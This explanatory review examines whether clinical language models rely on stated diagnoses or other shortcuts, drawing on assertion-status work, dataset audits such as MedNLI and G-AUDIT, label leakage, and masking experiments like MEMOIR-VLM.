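# Shortcut learning in clinical text: do language models use what a stated diagnosis says?

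## What it means for a model to use a clinical statement

Clinical notes are the free-text part of a medical record, such as admission histories, progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Hospitals and researchers use language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) to extract facts from these notes and to predict what will happen to patients. Trained models of every kind are prone to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. The model scores well on that data but fails where the feature no longer accompanies the answer. Clinical text adds a complication because the doctor has often already written the answer in the note, and a model that answers correctly may have used that statement or something else in the note.

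An invented note about a patient with a cough reads, "Low-grade fever since Tuesday. Chest X-ray clear, no evidence of pneumonia. No antibiotics. Home today." A model asked whether this patient has pneumonia could arrive at the correct answer, "no", in several ways.

The model could answer "no" because the sentence says there is no evidence of pneumonia. It could also rely on the word "pneumonia" alone. That should lead to "yes", but it will lead to "no" if the training notes are mostly radiology reports, where the word appears mainly in denials. The model could also rely on correlated text. Patients with pneumonia usually get an antibiotic, and this one didn't. The phrase "no evidence of" may come from a template that one department uses for its healthier patients, and a terse style may be typical of notes from the walk-in clinic. Finally, the model could use parametric knowledge, meaning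 what it learned in training and can produce without finding it in the supplied text. Most people with a cough and a mild fever don't have pneumonia, so "no" is a reasonable guess even without the note. All of these routes lead to the same answer on this note, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

An explicit statement is a passage that directly states the fact the model has to supply, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Its semantic content is what it asserts, in this case that the patient does not have pneumonia now. "Mother had pneumonia", "pneumonia in 2019" and "possible pneumonia" all mention the disease but assert different things about it. They differ in assertion status, which is whether a mentioned condition is affirmed, negated, uncertain, historical or attributed to a relative.

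### Assertion status

Researchers were working on assertion status long before large language models. Harkema, Dowling and colleagues (2009), in *Context*, presented an algorithm called ConText that infers it from simple lexical clues. *ContextD*, a paper on clinical notes in Dutch, describes how the algorithm works. ConText starts from defaults (the condition is not negated, it is recent, it belongs to the patient) and changes a default when the condition falls within the scope of a trigger phrase. "No signs of" applies to the text after it, normally to the end of the sentence, while "is ruled out" applies to the text before it. A list of phrases and a rule about their scope are therefore enough to get the invented note right for the right reason, so a system can use semantic content in a simple way. Such rules miss any phrase that isn't on the list.

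The *2010 i2b2/VA challenge on concepts, assertions, and relations in clinical text* (Uzuner, South and colleagues, 2011) made assertion classification a shared task, and its data are still a standard benchmark. According to *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025), the test set contains 12,592 mentions of a medical problem, of which 8,622 are labelled present and 2,594 absent. The other 1,376 are possible, hypothetical, conditional ("short of breath with one flight of stairs") or about someone else. A program that treated every mention as a diagnosis would be wrong on nearly a third of them. The i2b2 scheme has no separate label for past conditions, but *Assertion Detection Large Language Model In-context Learning LoRA Fine-tuning* (2024) also uses a dataset of sleep-related notes that has one.

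Kocaman and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify assertion status on the i2b2 examples. They report an overall score of 0.962, against 0.901 for OpenAI's GPT-4o working from instructions alone. The gap is hard to interpret. The team works for a company that sells clinical language software and was testing its own products. The data licence also forbade sending the notes to a cloud service, so GPT-4o got a version in which the team had replaced medical terms as well as personal details. Still, even the lower score, from a 2024 model, suggests that language models can usually name the assertion status of a condition when asked about it directly. Naming the status is a narrower task than using it. A model may classify "no evidence of pneumonia" as absent when asked about that phrase, but the word "pneumonia" may still shift its answer in the wrong direction when the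 question is about the whole patient.

### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to cover several problems already known by other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions.

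A shortcut is defined by how a rule performs on two kinds of test data. Developers usually split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts come from the same distribution and share any accidental correlation in the collection. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. A rule that only memorises the training examples fails the random-split test. A shortcut passes that test but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the intended solution passes both.

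Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location. Their medical example is a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In their language example, the model BERT did better than chance at picking out the correct line of argument in a dataset by detecting the word "not".

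Negation words can themselves be shortcuts. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveys several language datasets in which simple patterns such as negation are over-represented under one label, and models learn those patterns. A clinical model that answers "no" whenever a note contains many uses of "no" and "denies" would get the cough patient right, but it would be no better than one that counts the word "pneumonia".

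A shortcut can score well even if it ignores negation. Suppose we have notes from 1,000 patients, one each, and 200 of the patients have pneumonia. The word "pneumonia" occurs in 190 of those 200 notes and in 80 of the other 800, where it is always negated. A word-spotter, a program that answers "yes" if the word occurs and "no" otherwise, is right about 190 patients with pneumonia and 720 without it, so its accuracy is 91%. Answering "no" every time would give 80%.

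The word-spotter is nevertheless wrong on all 80 negated notes, the only ones in the collection where the word and the assertion disagree. Most of its correct answers (720 of 910) come from notes that never mention pneumonia, and its accuracy on the 270 notes that do is 70%. Its overall accuracy of 91% also depends on how often a hospital's notes state that pneumonia is absent. At a hospital whose radiology template puts "no evidence of pneumonia" into half of the 800 notes of patients without pneumonia, the same program's accuracy would fall to 59%, even though the patients are no sicker. A program that used assertion status would score 99% at both hospitals, missing only the ten patients with pneumonia whose notes never name it.

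The only way to find those ten is through the antibiotic, the X-ray description or the lab results, which is the same correlated text that earlier looked like a shortcut. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends on who is judging. Someone has to decide which evidence the model should use for a clinical task, because the data don't determine it, and the decision differs between tasks.

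### From a note to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Its attention mechanism weights words by their relevance in context, even when they are far apart (Sartori and Orrù, 2023, *Language models and psychological sciences*). This allows the model to connect "no evidence of" with "pneumonia", but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so in training.

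To get a prediction, a developer supplies the note, a question and a set of answer options, and looks at the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to the options. Normalising the scores turns them into probabilities. With two options,

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where the $z$ values are the logits. If "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 2.6, the probability of "yes" is about 0.20. Smaller models of the BERT type skip the answer options and put a classification layer on top of the network, which outputs a probability for each label directly.

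Researchers usually grade such probabilities by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we draw one patient with pneumonia and one without, the word-spotter finds the word in only the first patient's note in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of pairs. It gives both notes the same answer in another 14%, and counting these ties as half adds 7 percentage points. Its AUROC is therefore 0.925, which is higher than that of many published clinical models. In the hospital with the template, its AUROC is 0.725.

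Shortcuts usually show up as a drop like this when a correlation changes, and imaging researchers have produced one deliberately. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a disease classifier whose training data linked disease to the scanner that took the image. Its AUROC held up on test data that kept this link and dropped sharply on test data that did not. A classifier trained without the link stayed stable on both.

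Developers can use a language model zero-shot, with only instructions, or fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the task. The choice matters a great deal for hospital predictions. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on five tasks at NYU Langone Health in New York, including predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. Zero-shot GPT-4o had a mean AUROC of 59.5%, while Lang1-1B, a far smaller model that the team built from the hospital's own records and then fine-tuned, reached 85.2%. GPT-4o's score may be somewhat low because the researchers had no access to its logits and estimated each probability by counting its answers over ten runs, which leaves many ties. But even the best zero-shot model, DeepSeek R1, averaged only 72.5%.

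While Lang1 was still learning from unlabelled text, its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose steadily, but its zero-shot AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below chance. Finding an answer in a passage and forecasting an outcome from it seem to be separate abilities, and this evidence suggests that forecasting has to be learned from labelled examples. Those examples can also teach the model shortcuts, because fine-tuning reinforces any feature that predicts the label, whether that is the patient's breathing or the department's template. A model could reach an AUROC of 85% using either.

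### Extraction and early prediction

In extraction, a model reports what a note documents. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) gave 46 language models, none of them recent, 380 notes from two American hospitals and asked about 29 conditions one at a time. The best models had F1 scores of about 70 to 72%. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. One very small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, found every true case but had a precision of 15%, which is roughly what a program would get by answering "yes" to everything.

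In extraction, a model should use the explicit statement as its evidence. A model that answers "no pneumonia" because it found no antibiotic has made an error even when the answer is right, since it would give the same answer for a note that reads "pneumonia confirmed, patient declines treatment". F1 scores don't separate this error from others. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that some of their diagnoses had to be inferred from drugs or lab results, and that their prompt didn't tell the models to separate active conditions from past ones. A wrong answer in their data might mean that a model overlooked a statement, missed an inference, or mistook "history of" for a current illness.

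A model for early prediction must not depend on statements written after the prediction is due. Suppose a hospital wants to know on the day of admission which patients will develop pneumonia on the ward. The sentence "developed pneumonia on day 4" does not exist yet. If the developers train and test on complete records, the model learns to rely on that sentence and scores very well on the test, but the sentence will be missing when the model is used on the ward. This is a form of label leakage, in which the input contains the answer, or a trace of it, that would be missing in real use. It affects models that hospitals have put into service. The usual protection is to exclude text written after a cut-off time. Jiang and colleagues predict death in hospital from the history and physical examination note, which doctors write around admission. When they repeated this on older records from Boston,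 they kept admission notes written up to 120 hours after the patient arrived, which could include events from the first five days of the stay.

An extraction model should give answers that follow an explicitly stated diagnosis, but the same behaviour is a defect in an early-prediction model. Deleting diagnostic sentences from the training notes is therefore sensible for early prediction, but it would train an extraction model to do without the evidence it most needs. Anyone who claims that a model "relies on the stated diagnosis" has to say which task the model is meant to perform.

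### What each kind of test varies

A model can reach a correct answer in several ways, so researchers in this field always test models by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the results. The meaning of a result depends on what they changed. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the clinically relevant part of chest X-rays, and models trained on one large dataset still scored above chance. The rest of the image must therefore carry information about the disease label, but the models may still use the lungs when they are visible. Testing that would require leaving the lungs in the image and changing them. Similarly, deleting "no evidence of pneumonia" from a text is a different experiment from changing it to "evidence of pneumonia".

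| Test | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | How much of the input a simple model gets, for instance the question without the note | The examples and their labels |
| Ablation (removing or masking text) | Whether the explicit statement is present | The rest of the note, the question, the model |
| Reversal of a statement, such as a trial result | What the statement asserts | The surrounding text, the model |
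| Change to a decisive finding | One fact on which the right diagnosis or treatment depends | The other facts of the case |
| Invariance test | A detail that should not matter, such as wording or style | Every fact that determines the right answer |
| Probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) | The layer or activations from which the classifier tries to recover a property | The text and the model |
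| Intervention on representations | The internal activations themselves | The text and the model's trained weights |
| Evaluation of a hospital prediction model | Which notes count as available at the moment of prediction | The patients and their outcomes |
| Retraining | The training examples or the training objective | The test notes and, usually, the model's architecture |

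## Audits of clinical datasets: what can be guessed without reading the statement

A dataset audit tests the examples rather than a language model. The auditor uses a method too crude to understand the text, or hides the part of the input that a reader would need, and counts how often the answer is still right. If the score is well above chance, the dataset offers a shortcut. The word-spotter from the pneumonia example is one such method, and its 91% accuracy describes those thousand notes. It is no evidence that a particular language model spots words, because a model that used assertion status would get nearly all the same notes right. The audit does help interpret a model's score. If a crude method gets 60% on a dataset, a model's 65% is poor evidence that it understood anything, while a score of 95% needs an explanation beyond the crude method's shortcut.

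The classic audit of this kind is the input-only baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues proposed it in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) for the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to guess it. The researchers tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets, and on several of them the models clearly beat always guessing the most common label.

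### MedNLI

MedNLI is the clinical version of this task. It contains 14,049 pairs of premises and hypotheses. The premises are sentences from the past medical history sections of intensive care notes in MIMIC-III. For each premise, a physician wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each label covers a third of the data, so random guessing scores 33.3%.

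Romanov and Shivade (2018), who created MedNLI, reported in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* that a classifier with no access to the premises scored 61.9 on it, against 67.0 and 53.9 on two general-purpose datasets. They didn't identify the wording that made this possible, but Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) did in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*. They trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 62.6 on the test set. It did best on contradictions, with 345 of 474 labeled correctly, and worst on entailments (hypotheses that follow from the premise), with 255 of 474.

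To find the telltale words they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The physicians had to contradict notes about very sick people, and often did so by writing that the patient was fine. Typical terms in contradictions are "normal heart rhythm", "normal creatinine" and "no history of falls". Hypotheses that might be true tend to mention common conditions and habits that could accompany or explain the patient's illness, such as obesity, joint pain or smoking. Entailed hypotheses are vaguer than their premises (an "antibiotic" where the note names clindamycin) or contain a hedge like "possible" or "high risk". Each of the top fifteen terms for a label appears in less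 than half a percent of that label's training hypotheses, so the classifier's score probably comes from many weak cues.

Herlihy and Rudinger then added the premises back and checked whether the physicians had followed recognisable patterns. The strongest by far is the negation cue again, in a pattern they call "everything is fine". Of the pairs that fit it, 83.8% are contradictions, where an even spread across the three labels would give a third. Of the pairs that offer a probable cause, 57.8% are labelled "might be true", and of those that replace a specific term with a general one, only 45.2% are entailments.

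Herlihy and Rudinger infer that models trained on such datasets often exploit shallow heuristics. Their test doesn't establish this, because a classifier without the premise can use only the habits, while a model that gets both sentences might use the habits or the premise. When they gave fastText the premise as well, its score fell to 51. This classifier was therefore unable to relate the two sentences, and we can learn little from its failure about models that can.

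They also split MedNLI into an easy and a difficult part, using an algorithm that repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers and filters out the examples these get right. On the difficult part of the test set, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 40, close to the 37 from always giving the most common label. The procedure itself causes some of that drop, because it keeps the examples on which similar classifiers fail. Some of the difficult examples may also be mislabelled, because only one physician annotated each. Even so, the difficult part is a better test of a new model than the whole dataset, on which a classifier can score 29 points above chance using habits of wording alone.

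### Examination questions

Surface features of the answer options can reveal the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested for this in 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave a logistic classifier 11 surface features of each option, including its length, its position, whether it contained a negation or an absolute term, and how many words it shared with the question. They trained the classifier on three examinations and tested it on the fourth, repeating this so that each examination served once as the test. It picked the right option in 34.4% of questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Always picking the longest option gives 34.6%. The correct answers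 in these examinations therefore tend to be slightly longer than the wrong ones, and the other features add no predictive value beyond length.

The best language model in the study, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, scored 94.8%, with 44 errors. The surface classifier was wrong on 550 questions. Even if all 44 of GPT-5.2's errors were among those 550, it answered 92% of those questions correctly. It can't have been following the surface cues on the ones it got right, because the cues pointed to a wrong option.

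García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran a more formal comparison, adjusted for how hard each question was for human candidates. The odds of a correct model answer were 0.87 times as high when the cues gave the answer away (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04), which is compatible with no relation. A relation would have been hard to detect, because all 12 model configurations answered four fifths of the questions correctly. The result also covers only the 11 features, so a model could still have used other cues. It could also have remembered similar questions from its training, which the team warns the recent date of the examinations doesn't rule out.

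A cleverer baseline uses medical associations. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took 719 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing examination, that ask for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o extracted five clinical findings from each scenario and marked each one as affirmed or negated. A program then counted how often each candidate diagnosis occurs within 1,000 tokens of each affirmed finding in a huge collection of text, and scored the diagnosis $d$ as

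$$S_d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(C(d, x_i) + \delta\big) - (k-1)\log\big(C(d) + \delta\big)$$

Here $C(d, x_i)$ is the number of times the diagnosis occurs near finding $x_i$, $C(d)$ is the total number of times it occurs, $k$ is the number of affirmed findings, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The sum is larger for a diagnosis that often appears near the findings. The subtraction keeps a disease from scoring high just because people write about it often. The formula is a naive Bayes classifier, so it treats the findings as independent given the diagnosis.

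The program scored 46.7% using counts from the training text of OLMo Instruct 7B, a small open model, while OLMo scored 44.1%. Using counts from a reconstruction of LLaMA 65B's training text, the program scored 44.5%, while LLaMA scored 47.0%. Random guessing would score 20%.

The question-by-question results don't support the conclusion that OLMo works by something like counting. OLMo and the counting program were both right on 24.8% of the questions, whereas two unrelated methods with the same scores would both be right on 20.6%. OLMo was right on 53% of the questions that the program got right and 36% of those it got wrong. This overlap is far too small for two versions of the same procedure. Very different methods can have similar total scores, so an audit that compares only totals will miss the difference.

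The program also relies on a language model to read the questions and choose the findings, so it is less crude than it looks. Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller extractor, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered the score only to 44.0%. A doctor should also use an association between a finding and a disease, unlike the length of an answer option. OLMo 7B and LLaMA 65B are old, weak models by now, so matching them doesn't mean that counting could match a current one. On assertion status, the program discards negated findings. Only 16 of the 719 questions had any among the five findings that GPT-4o picked, so a set of questions like this can barely test whether a model handles negation.

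### Attributes recorded beside the text

The audits so far look for cues in the wording. Hospitals also store attributes such as the department or the patient's sex alongside a text or image, and a model could use any of these as a shortcut if it can infer the attribute from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a general audit for such shortcuts that extends the image-only method of *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the G-AUDIT paper, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

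G-AUDIT gives each attribute $A$ two scores. The utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label $Y$, which is how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. (The published measure also corrects for chance and for the number of categories.) The detectability is how well a separate model, trained for the purpose, can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a risk when both scores are high. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, the year of the image had a detectability of 0.862 and the highest utility of any attribute, 0.052, possibly because it stands in for the clinic or the camera. Skin colour was fairly detectable at 0.424, but its utility for predicting malignancy was zero, so a model had nothing to gain from it.

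A cue's utility can differ between hospitals even when its detectability is the same. In the invented collection of 1,000 notes, with 200 sick patients, the uncertainty about the label is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether the word "pneumonia" occurs removes 0.41 bits of that uncertainty, but only 0.12 bits at the hospital with the template. Detectability is perfect in both places because the word appears in the text. A model is therefore more likely to rely on the word if it is trained on the first hospital's notes.

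A model may predict an attribute from the text only because it has first inferred the label. If most patients with the disease are men, a model that detects the disease can guess the sex. Where the label shapes the text in this way, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate attribute predictor on the texts with each label, so that the label can't help predict the attribute.

Their clinical-text example is 5,201 snippets from records at Johns Hopkins, each consisting of a keyword such as "claims" or "refused" with ten words on either side. The task is to decide whether a snippet stigmatises the patient, with separate versions for credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For compliance and appearance, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex, so a model could do fairly well by recognising which department a snippet came from and guessing from that.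 This shortcut could still harm particular groups of patients, since obstetrics and gynaecology sees only women and about 95% of the paediatric patients in the data are Black. For credibility, all three attributes had a low utility.

Drenkow and colleagues present such results as hypotheses about what a model might exploit, which still need to be tested on an actual model. G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes, and these often won't include a department's template phrases or a caregiver's writing style. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from good evidence, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to experts in the field.

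### Diagnoses that the record already names

The most obvious thing to audit for a diagnosis model is whether its input already contains the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *EarlyDx*, using 154,834 emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV that ended in hospital admission. A model gets the records up to admission, including vital signs, radiology findings, home medications and diagnoses from earlier visits, and must write the patient's diagnoses in its own words. The reference answers are the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit. Because some of these couldn't have been known at admission, Li and colleagues had a language model check each one against the record. It rated 32.7% of the diagnoses as fully supported, and the main results use only those.

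They call a supported diagnosis explicit if its full title, or every content word in the title, appears verbatim in the input, and implicit otherwise. By this rule, 43% are explicit and 57% are implicit. They measured recall separately for each group.

| System | Recall on explicit diagnoses | Recall on implicit diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| General models, zero-shot (such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) | 37–65% (range across all zero-shot models) | 9–31% |
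| Medical models, zero-shot | within the same range | 3–6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, post-trained on EarlyDx | 74% | 56% |
| Retrieval (copies the diagnoses of the most similar training visit) | 22% | 8% |
| Clinician | 45% | 48% |

Li and colleagues conclude that zero-shot models mostly extract diagnoses that the record names and do badly when they have to infer one. Post-training (further training on more than 100,000 visits from the same hospital) closes much of the gap. The clinician does equally well on stated and implicit diagnoses, which they take as a sign that an expert reasons from the findings whether or not the diagnosis is written down. The medical models did worst on implicit diagnoses, but they are small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their medical training may not be the cause.

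These figures are inconsistent with the paper's main results, however. Recall on all supported diagnoses has to lie between recall on the explicit ones and recall on the implicit ones. For the zero-shot models that would be at most about 46%, yet the main results give Claude Opus 4.8 a recall of 83% and GPT-5.5 a recall of 77%. The clinician's overall recall is 68%, well above both 45% and 48%, and the post-trained model's is 54%, below its recall on either kind. The two sets of numbers must come from different cases or different scoring, and the main text doesn't explain which. If 83% is right and 43% of the diagnoses are explicit, Claude must have found around 70% of the implicit ones even if it found every explicit one. Until someone reconciles the figures, the claim that zero-shot models extract rather than infer is plausible but not established.

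String matching is also a doubtful test of "explicit". It misses paraphrases, so a record that mentions "CAD" doesn't count as naming coronary artery disease. For this reason Li and colleagues describe 43% as a lower bound on the share of diagnoses that a model could extract. But string matching can also overcount, because it ignores assertion status. The input includes old diagnoses, so "pneumonia" in a list from 2019 makes today's pneumonia count as explicit, and so does an early X-ray report that found no evidence of it. As described, the rule also doesn't require the words of a diagnosis title to be adjacent. The share of diagnoses that the record asserts could therefore be higher or lower than 43%. A fairer test would classify the assertion status of each mention, which language models already do well, and would count a diagnosis as explicit only if a passage affirms that the patient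 has it now.

Another EarlyDx check is closer to an input-only baseline. Li and colleagues gave their post-trained model only the patient's demographics and chief complaint (the stated reason for the visit), and its F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.34. GPT-5.5 scored 0.40 with the complete record, and always naming the three most common diagnoses scored 0.05. The best model can therefore achieve two thirds of its score without any test results or radiology reports. A chief complaint is legitimate evidence, so using it isn't a shortcut in itself, but a respectable F1 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model used the rest of the record.

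Even with a better definition of "explicit", the comparison would be confounded, because the explicit and implicit diagnoses are different diagnoses. The retrieval baseline copies from another patient's visit and extracts nothing from the current patient's record, yet it found 22% of the explicit diagnoses and only 8% of the implicit ones. The explicit diagnoses may be more common, or a named disease may make it easier to find a similar patient. The clinician's similar results on both kinds suggest that explicit diagnoses are not easier in general, though a clinician may also leave out a long-standing condition that the record already lists. Separating these explanations requires testing the same patient with the same diagnosis, once with the diagnostic words in the record and once with them masked.

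## Removing the stated diagnosis

The most direct test of whether a model depends on a stated diagnosis is to remove the statement from the note and run the model again. This ablation avoids the confounding in EarlyDx because the patient and the diagnosis stay the same.

### How the test works

The tester starts by searching the note for every passage that gives away the answer. For pneumonia that means the word itself, abbreviations such as "PNA", the billing code, and any mention outside the running text, for instance in a problem list. The tester then deletes these passages or masks them, which means replacing them with a neutral placeholder. Finally, the tester runs the model on both versions with the same question and compares the outputs. The effect of a statement $s$ in a note $x$ is

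$$\Delta(s) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus s})$$

where $y$ is the answer of interest and $x_{\setminus s}$ is the note without the statement. A positive value means that the statement made the answer more likely. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.80 on the cough patient's note and 0.74 once "no evidence of pneumonia" is gone. The effect is 0.06. This is small, but the model may still have used the phrase, because "Chest X-ray clear" remains in the note and supports the same answer.

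Differences in probability are hard to interpret when a model is very confident, so it helps to report the change in odds as well. A fall from 99.98% to 99.96% is only 0.02 percentage points, but it halves the odds, from about 5,000 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1.

To measure the effect over a whole test set, researchers usually report the change in accuracy or AUROC. Including notes that never contained the statement makes the effect look smaller, because those notes can't change. It also helps to delete an unrelated sentence of similar length from each note, which shows how much the output changes when nothing important is removed.

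### Masking at test time and retraining

A tester can train a model on complete notes and mask the stated diagnosis only in the test notes, which shows whether that model depends on it. The tester can also mask the training notes and train a new model, which shows whether the remaining text contains enough information to predict the answer. The results can differ a lot. The first model may do badly without the stated diagnosis because relying on it was the easiest thing to learn, while the new model may learn to use the symptoms and do nearly as well as the first did on complete notes.

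Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, plan to find undiagnosed patients from their medical records. The syndrome is an inherited disorder of connective tissue with very mobile joints and chronic pain, and patients wait 22 years on average for a diagnosis. The charts of undiagnosed patients won't name the syndrome, so a model that needs the name would be useless for them. The researchers will therefore mask the diagnostic vocabulary in the test records and measure positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who warrant an evaluation. If it drops substantially, for example by more than 10 percentage points at the same sensitivity, they will retrain on masked text and treat the retrained model as the one to deploy.

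It's good practice to set such a threshold before seeing any results, and there are none yet. But the list of masked words may be too broad, because it includes "hypermobility", which is part of the diagnosis but also a sign a doctor might notice in an undiagnosed patient. If performance drops, the team will have to work out whether removing the diagnosis or removing the physical sign caused it.

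Moon, He and Fan (2022), in *Effects of Information Masking in the Task-Specific Finetuning*, trained a BERT model to answer questions about clinical notes, replacing some or all mentions of the main medical concept in the question and the note with a dummy string. Masking every mention during training lowered accuracy by about 0.10, while masking a random 20% raised it by 0.01 to 0.02. They suspect that moderate masking pushes the model to learn from the context instead of matching particular words. The concept's name was therefore useful for training, but the experiment didn't measure how much accuracy a model trained without masking would lose if the name were missing from a new note.

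### Copied diagnoses in an Alzheimer's system

*MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that seemed to diagnose patients but was mostly copying. The system classifies people as cognitively normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. A neural network (the encoder) first converts a new patient's brain scans and cognitive test scores into a list of 512 numbers. A search then finds the 50 most similar people among 1,889 earlier participants. Each person has a caption, a short text with their age, sex, test scores, genotype and diagnosis. A second model, the reranker, compares the new patient's caption with those of the 20 best matches and keeps five. A language model gets these five captions, but no scans, and diagnoses the new patient.

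The language model Mistral 7B correctly diagnosed 94.7% of 150 test patients, 50 from each group. But each test patient's caption contained the correct diagnosis, so the reranker could pick neighbours with the same diagnosis, and the language model only had to copy it. Gidwani and colleagues removed the diagnosis from all captions and repeated the test. For comparison, they also took a majority vote of the neighbours' recorded diagnoses, without a language model.

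| Method | Accuracy with diagnoses in the captions | Accuracy with diagnoses masked |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.7% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Majority vote of the neighbours | 90.7% (92.7% elsewhere in the paper) | 67.3% |

Once the diagnoses were masked, no language model beat the vote, and the vote only matched the encoder's accuracy of 68.2%. Diagnoses leaking through the captions had raised the vote's accuracy by more than 23 points before any language model was involved, so most of Mistral's apparent advantage came from the reranker.

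The leaked diagnoses helped most where the legitimate evidence was weakest. Mistral identified 98% of patients with mild cognitive impairment when the diagnoses were visible; the encoder identified only 55%. When the task was only to separate normal people from those with dementia, which the scans and scores do well, masking the diagnoses lowered the vote's performance by just 1.5 points.

The comparison between the language models and the vote is not entirely fair, because the masking hid the neighbours' diagnoses from the models as well as the new patient's. The vote could still use the neighbours' diagnoses, while the models had to work from the neighbours' test scores and other details. Gidwani and colleagues call the masked setting realistic for deployment, but in real use only the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so a realistic test would hide only that. A language model that copied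 the most common diagnosis among the neighbours should then do about as well as the vote. The 94.7% is still an artefact, but the masked scores probably understate what the complete system could do.

Masking also changed the ranking of the models. Mistral had looked best, but Gidwani and colleagues conclude that the original ranking measured how faithfully a model copies the stated diagnosis. Without the diagnoses, Mistral called only one of the 150 patients cognitively normal, although 50 were. It may have treated captions full of dementia test scores as a sign of illness, in which case the 47.3% partly reflects how it reacts to an unfamiliar prompt. Separately, a third of MedGemma's answers didn't follow the required format. Parts of the paper's discussion still use the figures from before masking, for instance to argue that Mistral compensates for poor retrieval, even though Gidwani and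 colleagues warn against that reading in the results section.

### What masking can miss

Gidwani and colleagues could remove the diagnosis completely because a template had put it in one fixed field. A diagnosis is harder to remove from doctors' free text. Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, used the records of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital to distinguish wheeze, bronchitis, bronchopneumonia and upper respiratory infection. They replaced these terms and their variants with a placeholder, then trained classifiers on word frequencies and measurements such as oxygen saturation.

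They also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to check what a trained classifier was using. The field for the doctor's examination of the respiratory system had a suspiciously large influence. It contained phrases such as "wheeze present" that revealed the label, so the team dropped the whole field. They don't explain why that phrase remained when "wheeze" was on the list of masked words.

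Dropping the field removed legitimate diagnostic evidence along with the leak. Wheeze is one of the four labels, but it is also an examination finding that doctors hear through a stethoscope. The final classifiers found only 18 to 27% of bronchitis cases. Shetty and colleagues suggest that findings from listening to the chest might help, and the dropped field held that kind of information.

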